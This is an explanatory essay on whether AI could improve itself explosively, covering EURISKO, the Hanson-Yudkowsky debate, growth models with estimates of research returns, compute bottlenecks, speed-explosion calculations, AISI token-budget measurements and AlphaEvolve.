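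By the end of the decade, Lenat blamed EURISKO's limits on how little it knew. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argues that we learn mostly at the edge of what we already know, so whoever knows more learns faster. EURISKO knew perhaps ten thousand things, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat had therefore started Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand, and he expected it to know enough by about 1994 to learn mostly on its own.

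That never happened. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project collected about 30 million statements, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The failure is strong evidence against Lenat's remedy but weaker evidence against his diagnosis, because knowledge that people typed in one statement at a time may have been the wrong kind. Today's language models get their knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

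The disagreement matters because the two explanations imply different things to improve. Hanson noticed this in 2008. He found Lenat's theory quite plausible, and thought that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take its inventor's conclusion seriously. If AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, a better mind design will achieve less than Yudkowsky expects, and an explosion that starts from better design is less likely.

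Haase (1987), who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, gives a more mechanical explanation in *Discovery Systems*. Haase argues that discovery continues only if a program can use its new concepts as raw material for the next ones. AM got from sets to numbers with a rule that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that only the list's length remained. The step was brilliant, but the rule could do nothing with the structureless lists it had produced, and AM never used it again. On this account, neither more knowledge nor more insight would have helped until someone made AM able to build on its new concepts.

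These explanations are compatible, and nobody tested them separately by giving the same program more knowledge, better representations or a complete loop, one at a time.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers drew the broader lesson that it was a "bootstrap fallacy" to think a machine could improve itself without limit. They usually cited AM and EURISKO, ironically because those two had come closest. Hall replies that by the same reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. His main example is science, which as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist does. This is a good answer to the claim that every such process must stall, but it helps Yudkowsky less, because science has kept going with the same human brains throughout.

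### UberTool

Hanson had opened the debate by asking about tools. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relationships can form loops, in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the loops are short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die out, and he counts at most three in history that have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

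He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. A company called UberTool thinks it has found a set of tools that are fantastically good at improving one another. It plans to keep improving them privately until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. He asks what it would take to convince the reader that the chance was even that big.

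Hanson's closest real example of UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which built the first computer mouse but never came close to taking over anything. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do the same thing.

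Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky later put it in terms of *k*. Computers help people make better computers, but people still do much of the work, and a computer mouse does not design better mice, so *k* stays below 1. The outcome might have been different if each use of the mouse had made Engelbart more intelligent.

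Yudkowsky had guessed that a computer gave people an advantage of about 10 percent. Hanson found that absurdly low, even for the task of making better computer tools. Yudkowsky explained that he was counting only the improvement that goes back into making further tools, and that most office work doesn't contribute to that. One reader added that neutrons in a reactor don't choose what to do next, whereas an office worker can use a better computer for something other than making tools. This is a fair point about the economy as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish an AI from UberTool, because UberTool reinvests everything by design.

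The difference between the two carpenters does separate them, because an AI's improvements can change the designer itself. Hanson asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes of mental architecture, when many inventions have made new things open to change and very few have raised the rate of growth. EURISKO makes his question harder to dismiss, because its improvements did change the designer, and it still stalled. To show that a self-improving AI is the better investment, Yudkowsky would have needed evidence that *k* is higher when the designer changes than when only the tools do, but he had only the thought experiment with the mouse.

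### A multiplier without a unit

The four mechanisms help explain how people could use tools to make better tools for thousands of years without an explosion. A cascade such as the one from farming to writing can't repeat itself, and after each insight someone still has to find the next one. Loops among tools repeat, but people have to do part of the work in each round. The compiler example shows why removing people from the loop may not be enough to cause an explosion.

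But the argument depends on the size of *k*, which nobody knows how to measure for discoveries. Fermi could count neutrons because they are all alike, but Yudkowsky concedes that discoveries are all different and have no "common currency". For example, the same improvement to a line of code works only once. He therefore expects an AI's progress to be much less smooth than a reactor's and far harder to calculate.

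The estimate of *k* for EURISKO's run in mathematics depends heavily on what one counts. The program started with about 200 mathematical concepts, and after 500 hours it had found another 200 that Lenat agreed were interesting. That is one new concept for each old one, which looks like a *k* of about 1. But only 11 of them were valuable new heuristics, compared with the 50 that Lenat had put in for mathematics, which looks more like 0.2. Neither figure is a true multiplier, since nobody traced which concept led to which, but the first would suggest a process on the edge of sustaining itself and the second a process about to die out.

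A reader named Tyrrell objected at the time that the reactor story was a poor fit for Yudkowsky's side of the debate. Fermi had used a theory to predict correctly which layer would make the reactor go critical, while Yudkowsky was warning that something similar might happen but could not say when. Another reader replied that Hanson's numbers were no better, because he got them by drawing a rough line through a few very different historical events.

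The compiler's *k* was easy to work out because everything that mattered about it could be measured as speed. Economists who model research look for a similar measure, and compare the effort that goes into a technology with the resulting efficiency instead of counting discoveries.

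## Growth models of research done by people and machines

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a rule for how fast research improves a technology. Economists call such a rule an idea production function. *T* stands for the efficiency of the technology, such as how much a program gets done with a given amount of computing. *R* stands for the research input, such as the number of people working on it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the rule is

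d*T*/d*t* = *T*^*φ* · *R*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* determines how much a larger research effort helps. At *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but *λ* is usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *φ* determines how past progress affects new progress. At *φ* = 1, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage shrinks as the technology improves, because the team finds the easy ideas first. Economists write *β* for 1 − *φ*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, a team that has made its technology four times as efficient improves it at half the original percentage rate.

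When *β* is above zero, steady growth in efficiency takes a steadily growing research effort. Efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as the research input, where

*r* = *λ* / *β*

The returns to research effort measure how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Calculating them requires only two growth rates, which avoids the problem of counting discoveries that are all different.

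### When the technology does some of the research

So far people have done all the research. Now let the improving technology do part of it. The following formula is only an illustration and simpler than the published models:

*R* = *H*^(1−*a*) · *T*^*a*

*H* is a fixed amount of human thinking, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the improving technology in research. At *a* = 0.1, doubling the technology's efficiency adds about 7 percent to the research input. At *a* = 1, it doubles the research input. Putting this into the first equation gives

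d*T*/d*t* = constant · *T*^(*φ* + *aλ*)

This is the equation Ord used, with *φ* + *aλ* in place of *p*. Percentage growth speeds up if the exponent is above 1, which is the same as

*a* · *r* > 1

When *r* = 1.2, with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

| Weight of the technology in research (*a*) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
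|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% longer | 56 years |
| 0.5 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 0.83 | the same | 10 years |
| 1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

In this model, a tool and a mind differ in how much of the research work they multiply. A better saw helps a carpenter with a small part of designing the next saw, while better judgment helps with nearly all of it. This is a difference of degree, as Naam and Vinding hold, but there is a threshold between a weight of 0.8, where growth slows down, and 0.9, where it speeds up.

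The threshold falls as *r* rises. If *r* is 0.8, even an AI that did all the research on its successors would make slower and slower progress. If *r* is 3.5, a technology that accounted for less than a third of the research would be enough to cross the threshold.

### Reinvestment and diminishing returns

In 2008 Goetz asked for equations with specific numbers. Yudkowsky moved in that direction with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which he called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Minds can invest their thinking in larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs, and the return is the additional thinking this produces. He proposed that people on each side write down the return curves they believe in and work out which ones are already inconsistent with history. He left open which curve is right, and *a* · *r* is one simple way to quantify the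 return.

Thorstad objects to the growth premise largely because of diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find, and economists have measured falling research productivity in many industries. He adds that fast growth tends to run into bottlenecks and, eventually, physical limits.

In the model, *β* is above zero when ideas get harder to find. A research team of fixed size then cannot cause an explosion, but an explosion is possible if the team grows as the technology improves, as it is with Goetz's logarithmic returns. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which AI does all AI research, the hardware stays the same, and the software takes a month to double in effectiveness. At *r* = 3, the next doubling requires 26 percent more work, but twice as much AI labor is available, so it takes 19 days. The doublings after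 it take 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At *r* = 0.7, the next doubling requires 2.7 times as much work and takes 41 days, and the ones after it take 55, 74 and 100. Although the doublings slow down in this case, the software becomes about thirty times as effective in under a year.

Tools can also speed up progress even as ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the familiar examples of writing, printing and digital networks, which help people share knowledge so that more of them can work in parallel and repeat less of what others have done.

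Thorstad's argument is stronger against a long explosion than against a short one. Near a physical limit, *r* must fall toward zero, because no amount of research will bring further progress.

### Estimates of *r*

Because people have done nearly all research until now, economists can estimate *r* from the past and ask what would happen if AI took over the work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for the productivity of the US economy and for five kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds an estimate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the fall in the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and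 Houlden, 2025) starts from the estimate for computer vision and adjusts it for an AI that does research on fixed hardware.

| What improved | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess program Stockfish | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
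| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| AI software on fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson | none given | 0.5–2 |
| AI software on fixed hardware | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
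| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data allow both a process that speeds up and one that slows down. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of the research input. Each year, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent and the number of tests on the project's shared testing platform grew by 23 percent, which gives an *r* of 2.4. A statistical model that follows both series over time, and allows for sudden jumps like the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from the simple method, with growth in laboratory staff as the input.

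The other rows also have weaknesses. For each of the last four kinds of software in their study, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. For the US economy they had 66 yearly observations, but the number of researchers and productivity both rose so steadily that it is hard to separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They found no statistically significant evidence in these data that the number of researchers affected productivity. Ho and Whitfill also consider the available measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect.

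Forethought's estimate of *r* depends heavily on judgment. It starts with a value of 1.4 for the efficiency of training computer vision models. Davidson and Houlden double this, because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes possible, and to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. Without the initial doubling, which rests on small experiments and studies of human productivity, *r* would be below 1 even before the final cut.

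### Work that nothing can speed up

The formula *R* = *H*^(1−*a*) · *T*^*a* rests on the generous assumption that enough AI can make up for any shortage of human thinking. At *a* = 0.5, a millionfold gain in efficiency makes the research input a thousand times as large, although the people think no faster.

Suppose instead that a research project needs all its parts and that none can replace another. A fifth of the work, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as ever, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

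1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project speeds up 3.6-fold. If AI does its part a thousand times as fast, the project speeds up 4.98-fold, and no AI, however intelligent, can speed it up more than fivefold. Once research is close to that limit, its speed is nearly constant again, and further progress slows down if *β* is above zero, even if *r* is very high.

Economists describe the range between these two cases with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this elasticity implies if AI can do everything human researchers do but the compute for experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity is exactly 1, their condition for an explosion is the *a* · *r* threshold, where *a* is the weight of thinking relative to compute.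 (Forethought's 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute, so multiplying it by *a* would count the same obstacle twice.) If the elasticity is above 1, *r* alone has to exceed 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires *φ* above 1, which would mean even a fixed number of human researchers could produce one. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If thinking and compute can replace each other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. With 27 yearly observations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck. But larger models may need larger experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its biggest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero,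 which would make the bottleneck severe.

Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

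Eth and Davidson give reasons to think the bottleneck can be avoided. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose their experiments better and catch mistakes before running them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Training time is another obstacle, but it could shrink. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. Ord doubts this kind of shrinking series, and any efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model.

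In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how much recent AI progress came from more compute. They measured progress by how long the tasks that AI models can complete would take skilled people. According to Tadepalli, they attribute 46 percent of the growth in task length to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. On that estimate, over half the growth would disappear if compute stopped increasing, and even more would disappear if better algorithms also depend on larger experiments.

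### Two conditions at once

The fivefold cap holds only if the share of the work AI can't do stays at a fifth. If AI learns to do half of that work, the cap rises to tenfold. Tadepalli models this possibility. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. Progress increases both AI's efficiency on the tasks it can already do and its capability, the share of tasks it can do.

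A self-sustaining explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labor doesn't grow. Each condition has its own version of *r*, and the smaller of the two determines whether an explosion occurs. The human share of tasks doesn't have to reach zero, as long as it shrinks quickly enough.

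Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. One input, the speed of efficiency progress, accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result.

Tadepalli's estimate for capability makes the bold simplification that a task's difficulty is the time it takes a person, so an AI that can handle longer tasks can do a larger share of research. With his figures, each doubling of the task length an AI can handle lets it do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. A short task that requires unusual judgment would be an exception. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether either need would stop the process.

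### A reproduction number for research

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks whether a small improvement in an AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. The answer depends on how much the improvement could raise research productivity, what fraction of that gain gets through testing and training into the next system, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a reproduction number, which has the same threshold of 1 as the reactor's *k*.

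More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the process is sustaining itself. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of the cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, extra research effort cannot make a gain grow by more than half in six months.

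As in the reactor, feedback can speed up progress considerably even while the reproduction number stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, AI reaches an advanced level after 74 years, compared with 96 years without feedback and 5 years with the strongest feedback. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the inputs and Burtsev chose values for illustration. In every scenario with a fixed limit on progress, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again, although a new research approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

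Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together when none does alone, if each one's improvements help the others. This supports Chollet's view that the loop runs through a whole community of researchers and tools, but not his conclusion that better minds make little difference to the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate roughly where AI companies stand now. They multiply together the strengths of the links in the loop, which runs from better algorithms to more capable AI to more productive research and back to better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive.

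Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, averaged over the 16 points of progress since early 2025. They base this estimate on Anthropic staff's reports that AI had made them four times as productive, but think that figure is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average may understate the current gain.

The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. It is based on the assumption that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate a return of 1.9 for language models, which would lower the threshold to about 8 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it.

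### Better minds counted as more minds

Most of these models treat a better mind as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in an AI's abilities as a doubling of its software if it helps as much as running twice as many copies would. This allows all progress to be expressed as one number, but it assumes that enough ordinary minds can match a better one, which is part of what is in dispute. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough chimpanzees could too. Tadepalli's own model avoids this for research as a whole, since some tasks are beyond a given AI however many copies run, but within a single task it still allows more copies to make up for lower ability.

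If large numbers of researchers can't make up for a lack of ability, growth models based on past research may underestimate what a more intelligent AI could do and overestimate what millions of copies of a mediocre one could do. The estimates of *r* can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of ability, because they come from decades in which the number of researchers changed enormously but their brains did not.

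The models also tend to treat all abilities as one. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up research where a computer can check the result, such as making a training program run faster, without getting much better at work that is harder to test. They also expect growth to come in spurts. If training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one, progress is fast until the other accounts for most of the cost.

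Holding hardware fixed leaves out another feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train and run better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if better software alone would not. It is slower because it requires building chip factories, data centers and power plants, which local opposition can block. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

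## Why faster chips speed up an AI but not a human thinker

When an AI model answers a question, it carries out many arithmetic operations on its weights. A chip that does the arithmetic twice as fast gives the same answer in half the time, with no change to the model. A person with a faster computer gets search results and simulations sooner, but their neurons still limit how fast they can read, judge and remember them. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

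Better methods also spread faster among AIs than among people. A developer can install a better algorithm in every copy of a model at once, while a teacher with a better way to do long division has to teach it to one class after another, and some pupils will forget it.

A faster chip can improve a carpenter's tools, but it doesn't make the carpenter think faster. An AI can use the same chip in its tools and also run on it, so the chip can speed up its thinking as well.

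### Speed, copies and quality

Faster chips can make an AI think faster, and cheaper chips can make it possible to run more copies of it for the same money. Neither changes the quality of its thinking. Suppose a carpenter needs ten days to design a saw. If he worked ten times as fast, he would finish in one day. Ten carpenters at normal speed could produce ten designs in ten days, but none of them would finish sooner, because the later steps of a design depend on the earlier ones. A carpenter with better judgment might find a design that all of them would have missed.

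Forecasts often combine gains in speed with gains in the number of systems. Forethought, for example, models AI replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, with no gain in quality. If much of the work has to happen in order, this would speed up research more than replacing each researcher with 900 people, because a larger team still has to wait for one step to finish before starting the next.

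Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ranks the number of minds lowest, speed and brain size higher, and quality highest. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but ten slow processors can't always match a fast one. What speed adds is "serial causal depth", the length of a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. A processor from 2013 carries out a hundred times as many steps in a day. (A multiplication is a far simpler event than a remark, so this doesn't measure how fast a machine could think.)

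In the growth models, too, speeding up researchers has an advantage over adding more of them, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't add to the duplicated work that keeps *λ* below 1.

### The 36-month calculation

Chalmers traces the idea of a speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's own calculation is about the number of researchers. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years instead, so the same budget buys more of them, and they bring the cost down faster still. In symbols:

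d*N*/d*t* = *b* · *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 · *N*

*N* is the size of the research community, counting all the human computer scientists as 1, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *b* is the yearly budget. The constant 0.173 gives the four-year halving when *N* is 1. For any budget above zero, *N* reaches infinity at a finite date. If the yearly budget can buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. Cutting that budget by 99 percent lengthens the wait to a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long.

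Solomonoff did not believe the infinity that the equations produced. He wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next technology. He instead estimated a hundredfold increase in the research community within about eleven years.

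Yudkowsky's version of 1996, which Chalmers quotes, speeds up the researchers instead of adding more. Suppose that human designers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and that the designers are then themselves programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take 9 months by the calendar, and the doubling after that takes 4.5:

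18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After three years, the speed would be infinite. This assumes that the designers move to new chips only after each full doubling. If they benefited from every small improvement immediately, the first doubling would take 13 months and the whole series would take 26 months.

Chalmers combines the speed explosion with growth in intelligence. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and the first takes two years to design, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. He adds that physics rules out such unlimited growth, but human thinking is probably far below the physical limits.

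### Why the sum fails as a forecast

On the 18-month schedule, the tenth doubling takes about a day and the twentieth takes 90 seconds. In those 90 seconds, the designers would have to invent a new chip, build a factory for it, produce the chips and move themselves onto them. Thinking a million times as fast would help them invent the chip but do little to speed up building the factory. As with Ord's generation times, the series reaches infinity only if no part of a round takes a fixed amount of time.

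The starting assumption has also failed. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, but a processor's speed on a single chain of steps stopped doubling around 2004. Most of the gains since then have come from running more steps at once. Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he first made the argument, had given it up by 2013. By then he expected an AI to improve its algorithms and spread to existing computers long before it waited for a new chip factory.

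Experiments are another obstacle. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas mathematicians need little except thought. Yudkowsky suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their brains must be holding it back more than its instruments are. He takes such closures as evidence that most research is limited by thinking. But AI companies keep their chips running when the researchers go home, which puts AI research closer to astronomy. Even if a fast-thinking AI ordered better instruments, it would still have to wait for someone to build them.

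The sum also holds only if each doubling requires the same amount of thought. In the growth models, this means *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is zero. With *β* at 0.5 and *λ* at 1, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and the series adds up to 61 months. With *β* above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Yudkowsky still thinks the argument contains a hint. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power continued on the same line after computers had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improving them got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that coincidence. He argued that the 18 months came from what the engineers could do, and that engineers who got through a year of thought in 31 seconds would not still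 need 18 months of calendar time.

He goes further and argues that if the difficulty of improving chips had risen fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress. This doesn't follow, because Intel's research spending also grew exponentially. But computing power grew faster than spending, which suggests the returns to research effort on chips were above 1. If so, faster designers would have sped up progress, provided the rest of the process sped up too.

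### Intel with old computers

Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers design chips on computers full of Intel's chips, also came up in the 2008 debate, where the reader Tim Tyler kept pointing out that this loop already existed. Yudkowsky replied with a test for whether a feedback loop is strong. If $10,000 fell from the sky, someone who invests half of any windfall would earn more in every later year because of it, while someone who buys $100 of bonds a year regardless of income would not. Yudkowsky used the term "sustained recursion" for a loop that passes this test and keeps feeding its gains back in.

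For Intel, the windfall is computing power. Suppose the engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use them but not copy them. Yudkowsky guessed that not much would change, and that chips would double in 19 months or 17 instead of 18. Now suppose the engineers are programs running on Intel's chips, and someone gives them chips from six doublings ahead. They immediately work 64 times as fast. (He also had to suppose that robots, sensors and the customers for the chips all sped up.)

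Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and asked anyone who had to correct him. A reader named Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering, replied that more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion, because the engineers relied on simulating the physics of their chips. He wrote that a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. But the cycles had stayed about the same length, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known this.

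This was one engineer's rough estimate, but it was much better informed than Yudkowsky's. It suggests that the feedback loop among tools at Intel was strong, as Naam and Vinding would expect, yet no explosion followed.

Jed's answer also explains why. He assumed that the extra computing power would not improve manufacturing processes, which depend on physical experiments and determine how many transistors fit on a chip. Intel would therefore have produced more designs, and more unusual ones, with the same number of transistors. And the engineers' progress often depended on how quickly people could try out and adapt new software tools. Faster computers did not speed up that part of the work, but it would have gone faster if the engineers themselves had been running on the computers.

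Tyler thought Yudkowsky had calculated the wrong thing, because Intel's chips also help the people who make the software and monitors Intel uses. Counting only the computers at Intel does understate how much its chips help it design better ones. But those people think at the same speed as Intel's engineers, so including them adds more work that is limited by the speed of human thought.

### More computation for the same model

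An AI company can already give a model much more computing power and measure the effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with recent models by changing how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) they could use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures how long a skilled person would take to do the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

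With twenty times the computation and no change to their weights, the models could complete tasks seven times as long. About 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The models can spend the extra tokens on one long attempt, in which they notice and fix their mistakes, or on several separate attempts. One long attempt is more like giving a mind extra time to think, while separate attempts are more like running several copies of it.

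People also solve harder problems when they have more time, but an AI running on faster chips can do the extra thinking without taking longer.

A common objection is that a faster mind is not a cleverer one. Chalmers defines intelligence so that greater speed alone never counts as greater intelligence. A chimpanzee thinking a thousand times as fast would still not discover calculus. Chess shows a milder form of the problem. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for over thirty years, while playing strength rose only linearly in Elo points. The post presents this as evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, but Ord noted that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale.

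Better algorithms can improve performance more than faster hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. Rybka ran on a computer that did about a fifth as many operations per second, yet its rating was about 500 points higher. The hardware comparison is rough because Deep Blue also had special chess chips, but 500 points is a very large gap.

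AISI's results support the objection in some fields and weaken it in others. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running a program. In those fields, more steps let the same model solve problems it couldn't solve before, which is hard to distinguish from being cleverer. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year, the growth trend in task lengths was about 60 percent steeper with the large budget than with the small one. Speed and quality therefore reinforce each other, since improving a model's thinking also makes faster chips more useful.

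The supply of computation is growing quickly. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that chips can improve much more at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months, twice as fast as previously calculated. That total rises when companies buy more chips as well as when the chips get better, so it doesn't mean that any one AI thinks twice as fast every nine months.

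Much of the new computing capacity may go to running more copies of AI models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. The supply of fast memory limits how many chips companies can make, and slow construction of data centers could delay their use. Solomonoff had second thoughts about relying on a larger number of experts. He thought it was better to have "two experts in the same head" than in the same room, because people can pass on only a little of what they know by talking.

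### AlphaEvolve

An AI has also sped up the training of its own successors. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One program it improved multiplies large grids of numbers, which Google's computers do constantly while training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the program 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

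The two figures differ so much because the program accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Even if it had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. The rest of the process limits the gain, just as waiting for experiments limits a research project. AlphaEvolve would need to find 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time, nearly all of them in other parts of the process.

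Still, this is a real loop, and it produced results without a new factory. AlphaEvolve also cut the optimization work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It simplified a circuit for one of Google's upcoming AI chips, much as Intel's computers help design Intel's processors. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said the improvements take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

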